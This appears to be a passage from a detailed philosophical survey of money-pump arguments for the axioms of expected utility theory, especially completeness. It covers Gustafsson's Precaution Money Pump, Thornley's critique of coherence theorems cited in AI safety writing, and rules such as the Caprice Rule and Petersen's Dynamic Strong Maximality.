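Similarly, an agent with A ≻ B ≻ C and A ∥ C violates transitivity, but the upfront pump doesn't force them to pay. This pump exploits cyclic preferences by offering A⁻, B and C in turn to someone who already has A. Someone with cyclic preferences would swap A for C at the last offer, but this agent may keep A. They can therefore refuse every offer and end up with A, which they prefer to both A⁻ and B, so they have no decisive reason to accept A⁻ at the start.

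Gustafsson's pump for the corresponding tie, where A ≻ B ≻ C and A ∼ C, adds an offer of C⁺, a sweetened version of C, just before the offer of C. By precaution, the agent would take C⁺ rather than risk taking plain C at the next step. If the sweetening is small enough, they prefer B to C⁺, so they would take B when it is offered before C⁺. They also prefer A⁻ to B, so they pay at the start and end up with A⁻.

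Gustafsson applies this pump only to the tie and uses completeness to exclude the gap. The same offers also work against an agent with the gap, if the agent accepts precaution and does not prefer A to C⁺. The second assumption is modest because C⁺ improves on an option the agent could not rank against A. So precaution can replace completeness in these cases, for both transitivity and independence. This makes little difference to Gustafsson, who accepts both, but it shows more precisely what someone with gaps has to reject.

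The coffee drinker prefers three lumps of sugar to one but is indifferent between one and two and between two and three, so they have no gaps. Gustafsson's first method for such cases adds small charges to turn the ties into strict preferences. Suppose the drinker would pay two cents to have three lumps instead of one, and that a difference of one cent settles any tie. Then they prefer one lump for free to two lumps for one cent, two lumps for one cent to three lumps for two cents, and three lumps for two cents to one lump for free. These preferences form a cycle, which the upfront pump can exploit.

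The assumption that a one-cent charge breaks any indifference is a special case of transitivity. Gustafsson considers someone who is indifferent between a free trip to Austin and a free trip to Boston, and remains indifferent if the Boston trip costs $1. He replies that indifference that persists despite small charges behaves just like a preferential gap, so a version of his money pump against gaps exploits it. The argument for transitivity can therefore depend on the argument for completeness, even when the agent says they are indifferent.

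Gustafsson's second method uses bets instead of small charges. Let A, B and C be one, two and three lumps, and let a wheel have three equally likely colours.

| Bet | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Third | C | A | B |

The first bet is at least as good as the second on every colour and better on green, where it gives three lumps instead of one. Likewise, the second is better than the third on blue, and the third is better than the first on red. If the agent prefers one bet to another whenever it is worse on no colour and better on at least one, their preferences form a cycle.

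Mongin objects that the agent's preferences between the prizes may depend on the event. He imagines a climber who doesn't know how fit they will be in a year and must choose now between trips to three mountains. The climbs will all be equally dull if the climber is very fit, and equally horrendous if they are unfit. The climber will have a strict preference only if their fitness is fair, and then only between the highest and the lowest mountain. Betting on levels of fitness therefore yields one strict preference between bets instead of the three that a cycle needs. A colour wheel does not solve the problem, because the climber would still not know how fit they will be, whichever colour comes up. This objection limits only the second method.

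Neither method works when the agent has a preferential gap between two options. Charging the agent for one option need not make it prefer the other, and the dominance principle applies only if the agent ranks the prizes for every colour.

The argument for continuity, which falls slightly short of a money pump, has the same limitation. The career-chooser who scores both income and music violates the Archimedean axiom only because a tiny risk of a worse career leaves them unable to rank some options. In Gustafsson's argument, an agent pays a fixed amount to remove such a risk, however small. The career-chooser need not pay, because they cannot rank a safe career with a slightly lower income against the same career with the risk: the first is better for music and the second for income. Gustafsson therefore needs completeness to exclude such agents.

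### A recent case: ambiguity aversion

Elga and Gustafsson's money-pump argument against people who prefer known odds uses completeness in its proof. Someone will draw one ball from an urn known to be half red and half black, and one from an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions. Every winning bet pays $100. The agent prefers betting on red from the known urn to betting on red from the unknown urn, and likewise for black.

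The proof depends on what happens if the agent learns whether the two balls have the same colour.

| Balls drawn | Red, known urn | Red, unknown urn | Black, known urn | Black, unknown urn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both red | $100 | $100 | 0 | 0 |
| Both black | 0 | 0 | $100 | $100 |
| Known red, unknown black | $100 | 0 | 0 | $100 |
| Known black, unknown red | 0 | $100 | $100 | 0 |

Elga and Gustafsson assume that, after learning something, the agent compares bets only by what they pay in the cases that are still possible. If the colours match, the two bets on red pay the same, and so do the two bets on black, so the agent no longer prefers the known urn. If the colours differ, a bet on either colour from the known urn pays exactly when a bet on the other colour from the unknown urn does.

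The proof now divides into two cases. By completeness, an agent who has learned that the colours differ must do one of the following:

- Rank red from the unknown urn at least as high as red from the known urn. They have then lost their preference for the known urn on red, whichever answer they hear.
- Prefer red from the known urn. If we replace each bet by the one that pays the same when the colours differ, this means that they prefer black from the unknown urn to black from the known urn. They have then lost their preference for the known urn on black, whichever answer they hear.

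Either way, the agent can foresee that, whatever they learn, they will stop preferring the known urn for bets on one of the colours. Suppose the colour is red. The exploiter starts the agent with a bet on red from the known urn, which carries a $1 fee. The agent can pay another $1 to stop there. Otherwise, they will hear whether the colours match and can then swap their bet for one on red from the unknown urn with no fee.

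After either answer, the agent would regard the unknown urn as at least as good even without the fee, so they would swap. Refusing to pay therefore leads to the unknown urn. Souring continuity implies that the agent prefers the known urn even with a total fee of $2, if the unit of payment is small enough. So they pay the second dollar, although they could have kept the original bet for $1 by refusing every offer.

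Without completeness, there is a third case, in which the agent has no ranking of the two bets on red after hearing that the colours differ. This is plausible if the agent thinks the unknown urn's chance of red is somewhere between 40 and 60 per cent, because hearing that the colours differ then makes the chance that the known urn gave red range from 40 to 60 per cent too. The agent may then refuse to pay, swap if the colours match, and keep the known urn if they differ. This gives them the same winnings as their original bet, and they owe the fee only if the colours differ, so nothing requires them to pay the extra dollar.

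Elga and Gustafsson do not claim to cover such agents here, and refer to Gustafsson's separate arguments for completeness. Their argument is more general than earlier ones in other respects. As they describe it, Teddy Seidenfeld's 1988 result assumed an Archimedean condition and a stronger kind of backward induction, in addition to completeness. Elga and Gustafsson need only souring continuity and the assumption that the agent will choose rationally at points it can reach without choosing irrationally.

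### Consistency without an exploiter

Hammond's *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) derives completeness, transitivity and independence from consistency across decision trees, without appealing to losses. Grilo's *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (2026) gives a plain-language summary of the premises. The AI model Claude wrote the summary, and Hammond endorsed it.

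Hammond starts with a decision rule that specifies which options are acceptable at each choice point in every finite decision tree. Several options may be acceptable at a choice point, but at least one must be. Two trees with the same available consequences must have the same acceptable consequences, however they arrange the choices. What is acceptable at a choice point must depend only on the part of the tree still ahead.

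When all the probabilities are known, a rule meets these conditions if and only if it maximises a complete and transitive ranking that satisfies independence. Expected utility follows only if we add continuity, which roughly requires that an option acceptable at odds arbitrarily close to some given odds is also acceptable at those odds. The survival-first agent, who refuses any risk of death for a second candy bar, meets all the other conditions, so consistency across finite trees cannot exclude them. Hammond also adds continuity as a separate condition in a later result about avoiding predictable regret.

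Completeness seems to follow easily here because the rule must always accept something. In the discussion of Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni asked whether the result shows only that we can represent an agent's behaviour as complete, and Grilo agreed that it does. If the rule accepts both of two options, they count as equally good in Hammond's theorem, but someone who could not compare them and chose arbitrarily would behave the same way.

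This is right about a single pair of options, but Hammond's conditions do exclude the pattern of choices by which we recognise a gap. Suppose the rule accepts both options from A and B, both from A⁻ and B, but only A from A and A⁻. All three of the following trees offer A, A⁻ and B:

1. Take B, or go on to choose between A and A⁻. Only A is acceptable at the second choice, so A⁻ can never result.
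2. Take A, or go on to choose between A⁻ and B. Both are acceptable at the second choice, so going on could lead to A⁻. The first tree never leads to A⁻, so going on must be unacceptable, and only A can result.
3. Take A⁻, or go on to choose between A and B. Going on can lead to either A or B, and not going on leads to A⁻. So this tree cannot lead to A alone, as the second tree does.

No rule with this pattern meets Hammond's conditions. An agent who takes A in the second tree, and either A or B in the third, violates them because the arrangement of the tree affects their choices. But the agent loses nothing by this, since they never end up with A⁻ when they could have had A. Gustafsson notes that his ban on exploitation is weaker than Hammond's condition that different trees must lead to the same results. Hammond's theorem is therefore good evidence about what full consistency requires,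 but it does not show that an agent with gaps can be exploited.

In 2001, the economists Robin Cubitt and Robert Sugden formally defined what it means for behaviour to be invulnerable to money pumps. They added a requirement of maximal opportunism, which concerns how an agent treats chances to gain, and found that behaviour can meet both requirements without satisfying any of the standard consistency assumptions.

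Inconsistent choices can be safe from money pumps if they may depend on the past. For example, a candidate might take contract A over B, B over C and C over A in isolated choices, but never pay to get back a contract they have given up. The dean can lead them from A to C and from C to B, but cannot sell them A again. Gustafsson's assumption of separability excludes such behaviour. Cubitt and Sugden likewise needed two further conditions to derive choices that follow a complete and transitive ranking and satisfy the sure-thing principle, which is related to independence but applies to events.

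### Theorems that do not mention exploitation

The dependence on completeness also matters for Thornley's criticism of the theorems that writers on AI safety had cited. These were the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern, of Leonard Savage, and of Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey, which all derive a representation from axioms about preference, and Cox's theorem, which is about degrees of belief. None of these theorems involves a loss, and Dutch book arguments, which do, don't restrict preferences.

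Thornley traces the stronger claim to a 2007 paper on self-improving AI by Steve Omohundro, who tried to derive expected utility from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. According to Thornley, Omohundro overlooked completeness and so wrongly inferred that preferences without cycles must rank all the options. The woman choosing between law and the clarinet has preferences without cycles, but they leave the two careers unranked. Thornley also objects that Omohundro overlooked continuity, and that Omohundro's argument about lotteries relies on a 1987 paper by Green that assumes every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence.

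A commenter replied that Thornley was wrong to contrast theorems with arguments that rest on assumptions, because every theorem has assumptions too. Thornley answered that a theorem of the form "if an agent satisfies these axioms, it maximises expected utility" is true whether or not any agent satisfies them.

The commenter's better objection was that summaries in ordinary English rarely include all of a theorem's conditions. On this reading, the writers meant that an agent with complete and transitive preferences must maximise expected utility to avoid dominated strategies. The complete class theorem supports this claim, and one could use a money pump to establish transitivity. Thornley accepted the conditional claim but pointed out that the money pump for full transitivity also depends on completeness. The commenter replied that this was not a problem, because the claim was already conditional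 on completeness.

The commenter seems right about the conditional claim. But that claim supports a prediction about an artificial agent only if we have some other reason to expect the agent's preferences to be complete.

### What immunity supports without completeness

If we keep the other premises but drop completeness, an agent who is immune to money pumps still can't have a cycle of strict preferences, or a cycle of weak preferences that contains a strict one. They also can't reverse a preference when we mix in a third prospect, or have the Allais preferences. Gustafsson notes that avoiding cycles is not enough for immunity, because some agents without cyclic preferences can still be pumped for violating independence.

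We can combine these results by generalising the Allais pump. Take any finite list of an agent's strict preferences, X₁ ≻ Y₁, X₂ ≻ Y₂ and so on, between prospects with finitely many outcomes. By a standard result about linear inequalities, one of two things must be true:

- There is a utility function that gives every X on the list a higher expected utility than its Y.
- There are probabilities for the pairs on the list such that drawing a pair at random and receiving its X gives exactly the same overall chances as drawing a pair and receiving its Y.

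In the second case, the agent is exploitable. The exploiter draws a pair with those probabilities, gives the agent the pair's Y, and offers to swap it for the pair's X at a price of two small units of money. If the units are small enough, the agent would accept the swap whichever pair is drawn. Before the draw, the agent foresees paying two units for the same overall chances, so they pay one unit to avoid the procedure. The Allais pump is this scheme with the two Allais preferences and a fair coin.

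An agent who is immune to these pumps must therefore be in the first case, so for any finite list of their strict preferences, some expected utility maximiser shares all of them. We do not need completeness to show this, because the agent has a definite preference at every swap. We need foresight, separability, souring continuity and the assumption that a larger sure loss is worse when the chances are otherwise the same. We cannot extend the conclusion to infinite lists, because each finite list of the survival-first agent's preferences fits some utility function, but no single function fits all of that agent's preferences.

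This conclusion is weaker than the claim that the agent behaves like an expected utility maximiser, because the utility function fits the agent's preferences but may not fit their choices between options they cannot rank. Suppose the woman prefers the better-paid legal career to the original one and cannot rank either against the clarinet. Many utility functions agree with her one strict preference. But she might choose the clarinet over the better-paid legal career in one pairwise choice, and the original legal career over the clarinet in another. An expected utility maximiser would make both choices only if they valued the original legal career at least as highly as the better-paid one, and she prefers the better-paid one.

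## Money pumps aimed at incomplete preferences

Gustafsson argues for completeness first, so he cannot rely on the other three axioms. The difficulty is that an agent with a preferential gap lacks a preference exactly where an exploiter needs one.

### A loss that nothing forces

Suppose the woman who cannot rank law against the clarinet already holds an offer from a law firm (A). An orchestra also has a place (B). She has no ranking between the two, and would still have none if the legal job cost her $100 (A⁻). An exploiter announces two offers in advance:

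1. She may swap the legal job for the orchestra place. If she declines, she keeps the legal job and the exploiter leaves.
2. If she has swapped, she may swap back for $100.

If she accepts both offers, she pays $100 for a job she could have kept for nothing, and neither swap goes against her preferences. At the first offer, she gives up A for the chance to have B, which she does not consider worse. At the second, she chooses between B and A⁻, which she cannot rank. Gustafsson calls this the Single-Souring Money Pump.

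The candidate with cyclic preferences avoided the dean's first scheme by backward induction, because the candidate could predict the last trade. The woman can't make such a prediction, because her preferences don't determine whether she would pay to swap back or stay with the orchestra.

For the same reason the scheme is a poor way to make money. A money pump is forcing if rationality requires the agent to take every step towards the loss, and this one is not. If she stays with the orchestra, the exploiter has handed over one job in return for another, which may not be in their interest and is not against hers. (Strictly, Gustafsson says only that paying to swap back is "not irrational". In his terminology, rationality neither permits nor prohibits either option across a gap. Nothing in the argument depends on this.)

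A variant that goes back to Peter Hammond removes the safe first move. The woman must first decide whether to choose between A and B⁻ (the orchestra place at a cost of $100) or between A⁻ and B. In either case, she may end up paying $100 for something she could have had for free in the other. But she may also end up with A or B at no cost, so this version doesn't force her to pay either.

### The case for precaution

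Still, if the woman accepts both offers, something seems to have gone wrong. Gustafsson argues that her mistake was the first swap, and that it was a mistake even if she then stays with the orchestra. His principle, Minimal Unidimensional Precaution, covers agents who can either take X or move on to a choice between Y and X⁻, a soured version of X. If they prefer X to X⁻, do not prefer Y to X⁻, and know the whole decision problem, rationality requires them to take X.

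He derives the principle from four premises:

1. *The Irrationality of Single Sourings.* Moving on and then choosing X⁻ is an irrational sequence of choices.
2. *Rational Decomposition.* If an agent's beliefs and preferences are not irrational, any irrational sequence of choices they make contains at least one irrational choice.
3. *Decision-tree separability.* Only what the agent can still reach matters.
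4. *Future-Choice Independence.* Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, though it may depend on what they expect to choose.

Suppose that the woman makes the first swap and that nothing about her beliefs, preferences or choices is irrational. If she then paid the $100, her beliefs and preferences up to that point would be the same, so by premise 4 they would still not be irrational. By premise 1 her two choices together would be irrational, and by premise 2 one of them would be irrational by itself. By premise 3 it could not be the second, since only A⁻ and B would remain and she does not prefer B, so it would be the first. But by premise 4, whether the first swap is irrational does not depend on what she does afterwards. It is therefore irrational even if she stays with the orchestra, which contradicts the assumption.

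The first premise extends the ban on paying for what one could have kept. It also bans paying for an X that the agent never owned but could have taken for free. The forcing pump below depends on this extension.

Gustafsson defends the second premise by asking how a rule against a sequence of choices could guide someone who breaks no rule at any moment. People make the choices in a sequence one at a time. If the rule makes the last choice irrational, then the sequence contains an irrational choice, as the premise says. Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who repeatedly accepts a little more pain for a little more money and ends up wishing to return to the start, is a well-known apparent counterexample. Gustafsson sets it aside because the self-torturer's preferences are cyclic, and so already irrational.

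Wlodek Rabinowicz offers a counterexample without cycles. Suppose the woman is undecided between two complete rankings, B ≻ A ≻ A⁻ and A ≻ A⁻ ≻ B. The first supports swapping A for B, the second supports swapping B for A⁻, and both count against making the two swaps in turn. Rationality might then forbid the pair of swaps without forbidding either one. Gustafsson replies that in the original example she assesses each swap as if it were the only one. Rabinowicz suggested a repair in which she is wrongly confident that she will stay with the orchestra. Gustafsson answers that she still cannot, at any moment, work out from the prohibition on the pair what to avoid.

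The third premise also appears in the pump against cycles. By the second offer, the woman can no longer have the legal job for free, and refusing A⁻ because of that loss would be honouring a sunk cost. She regrets giving up A, but she has no reason to regret the second swap, in which she turned down only an option she does not prefer to A⁻.

In 2016, Gustafsson rejected the fourth premise. He held that the later choice of A⁻ makes the first swap irrational, and that the swap would have been rational if the agent had stayed with B. He now finds it implausible that the rationality of a choice depends on later events.

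### The Precaution Money Pump

Precaution protects the woman from the first scheme by telling her to keep the legal job, but Gustafsson builds another scheme in which an agent who follows this rule has to pay. The woman again starts with the legal job. A⁻ is that job at a cost of $100, A⁻⁻ is that job at a cost of $200, and B⁻ is the orchestra place at a cost of $100. She prefers paying less to paying more for the same job, but none of these charges is large enough for her to rank law against the orchestra.

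| Choice point | Accept and stop with | Refusing leads to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ (legal job, pay $100) | A⁻⁻ or B, by way of point 2 | A⁻, by precaution |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ (legal job, pay $200) | B, by way of point 3 | Either |
| 3 | B (orchestra, free) | A or B⁻, by way of point 4 | B, by precaution |
| 4 | B⁻ (orchestra, pay $100) | A (legal job, free) | Either |

At the last point, she chooses between the legal job for free and the orchestra place for $100, and may take either. At point 3, she can have the orchestra place for free. If she refuses it, she risks paying $100 for the same place at the last point, and she does not prefer the legal job to the place at that price. Precaution therefore requires her to accept the free place at point 3.

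Refusing at point 2 therefore leads to the orchestra place, and accepting leads to the legal job at $200. She cannot rank these outcomes, so here too she may do either. At point 1 she can keep the legal job for $100. If she refuses, she may end up paying $200 for it at point 2, or she may end up with the orchestra place, which she does not prefer to the job at $100. Precaution applies again and requires her to pay the $100. Yet she could have kept the job for free by refusing all four offers.

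This pump is forcing, because rationality, on Gustafsson's view, requires the only move she makes. Unlike the upfront pump against cycles, it passes through a point (the second) at which she may rationally go on. It still does not require her to trust her own rationality after a mistake, as Gustafsson shows by ruling out the possibilities in turn:

- Suppose she could reach all four points without an irrational choice. She would then trust herself at each of them, and precaution would make it irrational to refuse at point 3. But that is the only way to reach point 4.
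- Suppose she could reach the first three. Refusing at point 3 would have to be irrational, so she would take the orchestra place there and might do either at point 2. Precaution would then make it irrational to refuse at point 1, which is the only way to reach the others.
- Suppose she could reach only the first two. She would have to accept at point 2 and pay $200. Since she would rather pay $100, refusing at point 1 would again be irrational.

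In every case she pays at the start. If her preferences and gaps persist when the sums change a little, an exploiter can line up many rounds of the scheme, with the largest payment first, and she pays a large sum to avoid the whole series.

### Shared premises and additional ones

The upfront pump of Gustafsson and Rabinowicz against cyclic preferences needs much less than this one.

| Premise | Pump against cycles | Pump against gaps |
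|---|---|---|
| Backward induction at points the agent can reach without irrational choices | Yes | Yes |
| Knowingly paying for what one could have kept for free is irrational | Yes | Yes |
| One possible case of forced loss is enough to condemn the preferences | Yes | Yes |
| The series of offers is possible | Yes | Yes |
| Decision-tree separability | Yes | Yes |
| Souring continuity | Yes | No |
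| A gap survives some souring of at least one option | No | Yes |
| If it survives a souring of one option, it survives some souring of the other | No | Yes |
| The Irrationality of Single Sourings | No | Yes |
| Rational Decomposition | No | Yes |
| Future-Choice Independence | No | Yes |

The last three rows are needed only to derive precaution, so anyone who finds precaution obvious can assume it and drop those rows. The first premise about gaps is part of Gustafsson's definition of a gap, which leaves two substantive additions, precaution and the symmetry of gaps.

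Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, reject a principle because it leads to cyclic preferences, which they consider irrational given the upfront money pump. Since they are discussing agents with incomplete preferences, a critic could object that there are money pumps against incomplete preferences too. Francis and Gustafsson answer that those pumps need more assumptions than the best pumps against cyclic preferences. One can therefore consistently accept the argument for acyclicity and reject the argument for completeness.

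### Trusting one's later choice

Suppose the woman has faced many choices across a gap and has always kept what she had. So before the first swap in the Single-Souring Money Pump, she is certain that she would stay with the orchestra. Precaution still forbids the swap. This is hard to accept, because she expects to end up with the orchestra place for free, and she does not consider that worse than the legal job.

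Gustafsson replies that none of his premises concerns what the agent expects, so they should be as plausible for someone who is certain of following a tie-breaking rule as for anyone else. He suspects that people find the result puzzling because they have a different objection in mind, perhaps that it would be irrational for the woman to break such a rule once she is certain of following it. Accepting this would block the derivation, but it would mean giving up separability, since nothing still ahead of her at the second offer favours the orchestra.

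The derivation covers the woman who is certain, so if its conclusion is wrong about her, one of its premises is wrong. The first looks vulnerable. Suppose that, to her own surprise, she does pay to swap back. She knew every offer in advance but wrongly predicted her own choice, though she had good evidence for her prediction. A loss that results from a reasonable false belief is not normally a sign of irrationality, which is why the agent in a money pump has to know the offers beforehand. The premise requires her to know the decision problem but not to foresee her own choices, and a defender of incomplete preferences can accept it only for agents who have no good reason to expect that they will choose well.

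This objection can hold even if separability is true. The woman can accept that paying to swap back would be rational and still predict, from experience, that she won't do it. The objection is also consistent with Future-Choice Independence, which lets the status of a choice depend on expectations. With the first premise restricted in this way, Gustafsson's proof cannot begin for an agent with well-founded confidence. In the longer pump, such an agent can refuse every offer and keep the legal job.

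Precaution has more appeal for someone who cannot predict what they will do, but it does not follow from their preferences between the possible results. Suppose law scores 8 for income and 3 for music, the orchestra scores 3 and 8, and paying to return to law lowers its income score to 7.9. The woman ranks one prospect at least as high as another only if its expected score is at least as high on both scales. If she thinks she is 99 per cent likely to pay to swap back, the first swap gives her expected scores of about 7.85 for income and 3.05 for music, while keeping the legal job gives her 8 and 3. She has no ranking between the two, and the same is true at every probability short of certainty, because any chance of staying in the orchestra raises the expected score for music. Precaution nevertheless requires her to keep the legal job.

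Everyday examples of caution give the principle only limited support, because it adds nothing when an agent's preferences are complete and transitive. If such an agent does not prefer Y to X⁻, they rank X⁻ at least as high as Y. Since they prefer X to X⁻, they also prefer X to Y. They therefore prefer X to anything they could get by moving on, and need no special principle to choose it. When preferences are incomplete, the principle also rules out moving on to something the agent does not consider worse than X. Only cases with incomplete preferences can support that further requirement.

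### "No upside"

Gustafsson offers a second argument, which he calls slightly less conclusive, for a more general rule called precautionary backward induction. The rule compares options by the results each could lead to if the agent's later choices were not irrational. It forbids an option if one of its results is worse than some result of the alternative and no result of the alternative is worse than any result of the option. In the Single-Souring Money Pump, the first swap could lead to A⁻, which is worse than A, and could not lead to anything the woman prefers to A, so the rule forbids the swap.

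But the orchestra place does have an upside, because it offers more music. The woman merely does not prefer it overall. To say that the swap has no upside, one has to treat a result that she cannot rank against A as if it counted neither for nor against the swap. Francis and Gustafsson give a good reason not to treat unranked results this way. Let A⁺ be the legal job with a raise, which she prefers to A but cannot rank against B, and let a wheel with three equally likely colours decide what she gets:

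| Gamble | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A⁺ | B | A |
| Second | A | A⁺ | B |
| Third | B | A | A⁺ |

On red, she prefers the first gamble's result to the second's. On blue and green, she cannot rank the two results. If unranked results count as neutral, she should prefer the first gamble to the second. By the same reasoning, she should prefer the second to the third because of their results on blue, and the third to the first because of their results on green. Her preferences would then form a cycle, although all three gambles give her the same chances of the same three jobs.

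Francis and Gustafsson conclude that an agent should weigh the considerations behind a gap in preference even when they don't produce an overall preference. For example, someone choosing between law and poetry can see a financial reason to choose law and expect more personal fulfilment from poetry. If that is right, there is also some reason to make the first swap in the pump.

Precautionary backward induction does not produce this cycle, because each of the three gambles could turn out worse than some result of the others, so the rule never applies to them. The four-premise derivation of precaution does not treat unranked results as neutral. The cycle does weaken the informal idea that makes precaution attractive, so the case for precaution depends more on the derivation's premises.

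### Losses on one side of a gap

The other addition is that if a gap between two options remains when one is made slightly worse, it also remains when the other is made slightly worse instead. Gustafsson infers this from the perplexity behind the gap.

The pump works only if some charge for the orchestra place would not make the woman prefer the legal job. Suppose instead that any charge, however small, would. She would then take the legal job for free at point 4. At point 3 she might take the orchestra place or go on to the legal job, both for free. Refusing at points 1 and 2 would therefore lead to one of the two jobs at no cost, so she would refuse if she followed precautionary backward induction. Exchanging the roles of the two jobs does not help the exploiter. The woman would start with the orchestra place, and she would rather give it up for the legal job than pay to keep it.

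For most agents with gaps, though, the premise is safe without any appeal to perplexity. Suppose a set of utility functions represents the woman's preferences, and that a small enough charge makes only a small difference to each function. If she has a gap, at least one function ranks law above the orchestra and at least one ranks the orchestra above law. A small enough charge on either job reverses neither ranking, so the gap remains whichever job carries the charge.

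The premise can fail if her preferences also violate continuity. Suppose that a charge is the only way to make either job worse, and that she prefers one option to another only if it is better on both of two views of her situation. On the first view, the legal job is worth $1,000 more to her than the orchestra place. On the second, they are worth exactly the same, but the orchestra place wins ties because it offers music. She therefore cannot rank the two jobs, even if the legal job costs $100. But if the orchestra place costs even one cent, the legal job is better on both views. Because only the legal job can become worse while the two remain unranked, she loses nothing to the Precaution Money Pump.

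She is not obviously confused, but she is a rather special case. If she prefers one option to another and the second view supports that preference only by breaking a tie, she will not pay any charge, however small, to get the option she prefers. This violates souring continuity, so the pumps against other violations of expected utility theory do not fully cover her either.

Gustafsson considers a different exception. Someone may be unable to compare existing with never existing, and there seems to be no slightly worse version of never existing. He responds by restricting both expected utility theory and the symmetry premise to outcomes that could result from some decision the agent might face. This excludes the exception because nobody faces a choice that could lead to their never having existed. The restriction barely weakens his argument. Of the two additions, symmetry is much easier to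 defend, so a critic of the pump does better to reject precaution.

### A behavioural argument

Gustafsson later published a second argument, *A Behavioural Money-Pump Argument for Completeness*, in *Theory and Decision* in 2025. Francis and Gustafsson cite it alongside the Precaution Money Pump when they concede that money pumps against incomplete preferences need the additional assumptions.

How much a behavioural approach helps depends on which premise one doubts. In the book, a preference is a disposition to arrive at a mental ranking. If a preference is instead a disposition to choose, a gap has to be a pattern of choices. The woman sometimes takes law and sometimes the orchestra, she still varies in this way when law costs $100, and she never pays $100 for a job that she can have for free. One can then check the symmetry premise without speculating about her perplexity, by charging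 for the orchestra place and seeing whether she still sometimes takes it.

Precaution is harder to replace, because the woman can also use a record of her choices as evidence of what she will do. Suppose that in the Single-Souring Money Pump she pays to swap back three times in ten. An exploiter to whom the two jobs are worth the same then gains $30 on average and risks nothing. The scheme is more profitable than it looked, but it still doesn't force a loss in any single case. If she never pays to return to a job she has just given up, though she sometimes takes the same job at the same price when it is offered on its own, the exploiter gains nothing. Her choices then depend on what she has already turned down. A behavioural argument against them has to assume separability, or something close to it, because there is no loss to cite.

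## Rules of choice that protect an agent with incomplete preferences

The woman who cannot rank law against the orchestra loses money only if she combines two choices, each reasonable on its own. Several writers have proposed rules that forbid that combination without changing her preferences.

Two small decision trees distinguish most of these rules. In both, she starts with the legal job (A) and may swap it for the orchestra place (B). She receives a second offer only if she swaps. In the souring tree, which is the Single-Souring Money Pump, the second offer is the legal job at a cost of $100 (A⁻). In the sweetening tree, it is the legal job with a raise (A⁺). She knows the offers in advance and cannot rank the orchestra against any version of the legal job.

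### From vetoes to plans

The simplest rule is to trade only for something she prefers to what she already has. She then refuses the orchestra place in both trees and keeps A. This protects her from paying, but in the sweetening tree she ends up with a worse job than one she could have had for free. She misses the raise because she can get from A to A⁺ only by first accepting B.

Thornley suggests a different rule, under which an agent never chooses an option she considers worse than one she previously turned down. In the souring tree, she may still swap law for the orchestra. But if she does, she has turned down A, so she will not pay to swap back, because that would leave her with A⁻, which she considers worse than A. Staying with the orchestra does not go against her current preferences, because she does not prefer A⁻ to B.

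Thornley proves that the rule never requires the agent to choose against her preferences in any tree, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows the tree and she uses backward induction. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule conflicts with her preferences only if it excludes Y for being worse than X and she prefers Y to Z. By transitivity, Z is then also worse than X. But then she would have foreseen that turning down X would leave her with something worse, and she would have taken X.

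However, the rule does not constrain her first choice, because she has not yet turned anything down. It allows her to keep A in the sweetening tree, and to pay $100 at the first offer of the Precaution Money Pump to secure the legal job (A⁻). She foresees that refusing would lead to either the legal job or the orchestra place without paying, but she need not prefer that uncertain prospect to A⁻.

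Thornley later proposed the Caprice Rule, which compares whole sequences of trades and so also covers the agent's first choice. Under this rule, the agent must not make a sequence of trades if another available sequence has a result that is at least as good on each of her utility functions and better on at least one. She may choose arbitrarily among the remaining sequences. The table shows what the agent may end up with under each rule.

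| Rule | Souring tree | Sweetening tree | Precaution Money Pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade only for something preferred | A | A | A |
| Never take something worse than a rejected option | A or B | A, B or A⁺ | A, B or A⁻ |
| Caprice Rule | A or B | B or A⁺ | A or B |
| Precautionary backward induction | A | B or A⁺ | A⁻ |

The last rule, Gustafsson's, is the only one that requires her to pay. Like the Caprice Rule, it requires her to make the first swap in the sweetening tree, which could lead to A⁺ and cannot lead to anything worse than A. The two rules differ when a later choice could go badly. Gustafsson's rule requires her to take into account every later choice that is not irrational, while the Caprice Rule lets her count on herself not to make the bad ones.

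Chance events cause another problem for Thornley's first rule. If an agent turns down a safe job to start a business and the business fails, every job still open to her may be worse than the one she turned down, so nothing she can do will satisfy the rule. In such cases she has to compare plans, which specify what she would do after each chance event.

### Petersen's theorems

Petersen (2023) proves in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* that a rule for choosing among plans can protect agents with incomplete preferences even under uncertainty. The theorems cover decision trees of any finite size. At some points in a tree the agent chooses, and at others a chance event to which the agent assigns probabilities occurs. The agent's preferences must stay the same throughout and be Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of weak preferences contains a strict one. They need not be transitive.

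The rule builds on Strong Maximality, which Bradley (2015) proposed for single choices in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*. The agent removes every option that is worse than another on the menu, then removes any option that is tied with one already removed, and repeats this until no more can be removed. Bradley shows that Suzumura consistency is necessary and sufficient for at least one option always to remain.

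For transitive preferences, the second step changes nothing, because any option tied with a worse one is also worse. But suppose A ≻ B and B ∼ C, with no ranking between A and C. If only B and C are on the menu, the agent may choose either. If A is also on the menu, the first step removes B because A is preferred to it, and the second step removes C because it is tied with B.

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies this idea to plans. At each choice point, the agent first applies Strong Maximality to the plans still available and discards those it excludes. It then picks a remaining plan that no better plan excluded earlier in the tree. At the second offer in the souring tree, staying with the orchestra and paying to swap back both pass the first test, because the woman cannot rank B against A⁻. But at the start, swapping twice was worse than keeping the legal job, so only staying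 with the orchestra passes the second test.

Petersen calls an agent unexploitable if it is immune to every forcing money pump, and opportunistic if it is also immune to the non-forcing ones, in which its preferences allow but do not require it to accept a sure loss or miss a sure gain. An agent that is both is invulnerable. This standard is demanding, since even an expected utility maximiser misses a sure gain when it faces an endless series of improving offers. Petersen's decision trees exclude that case because they are finite.

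If there are no chance events, a forcing pump cannot exploit a Suzumura-consistent agent that applies Strong Maximality to one choice at a time, without foresight. A pump could force such an agent into a loss only if the agent's preferences contained a cycle of the kind that Suzumura consistency excludes. The Precaution Money Pump is not a counterexample, because the agent's preferences require the payment only in combination with the principle of precaution.

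The results on opportunism depend on how the agent plans:

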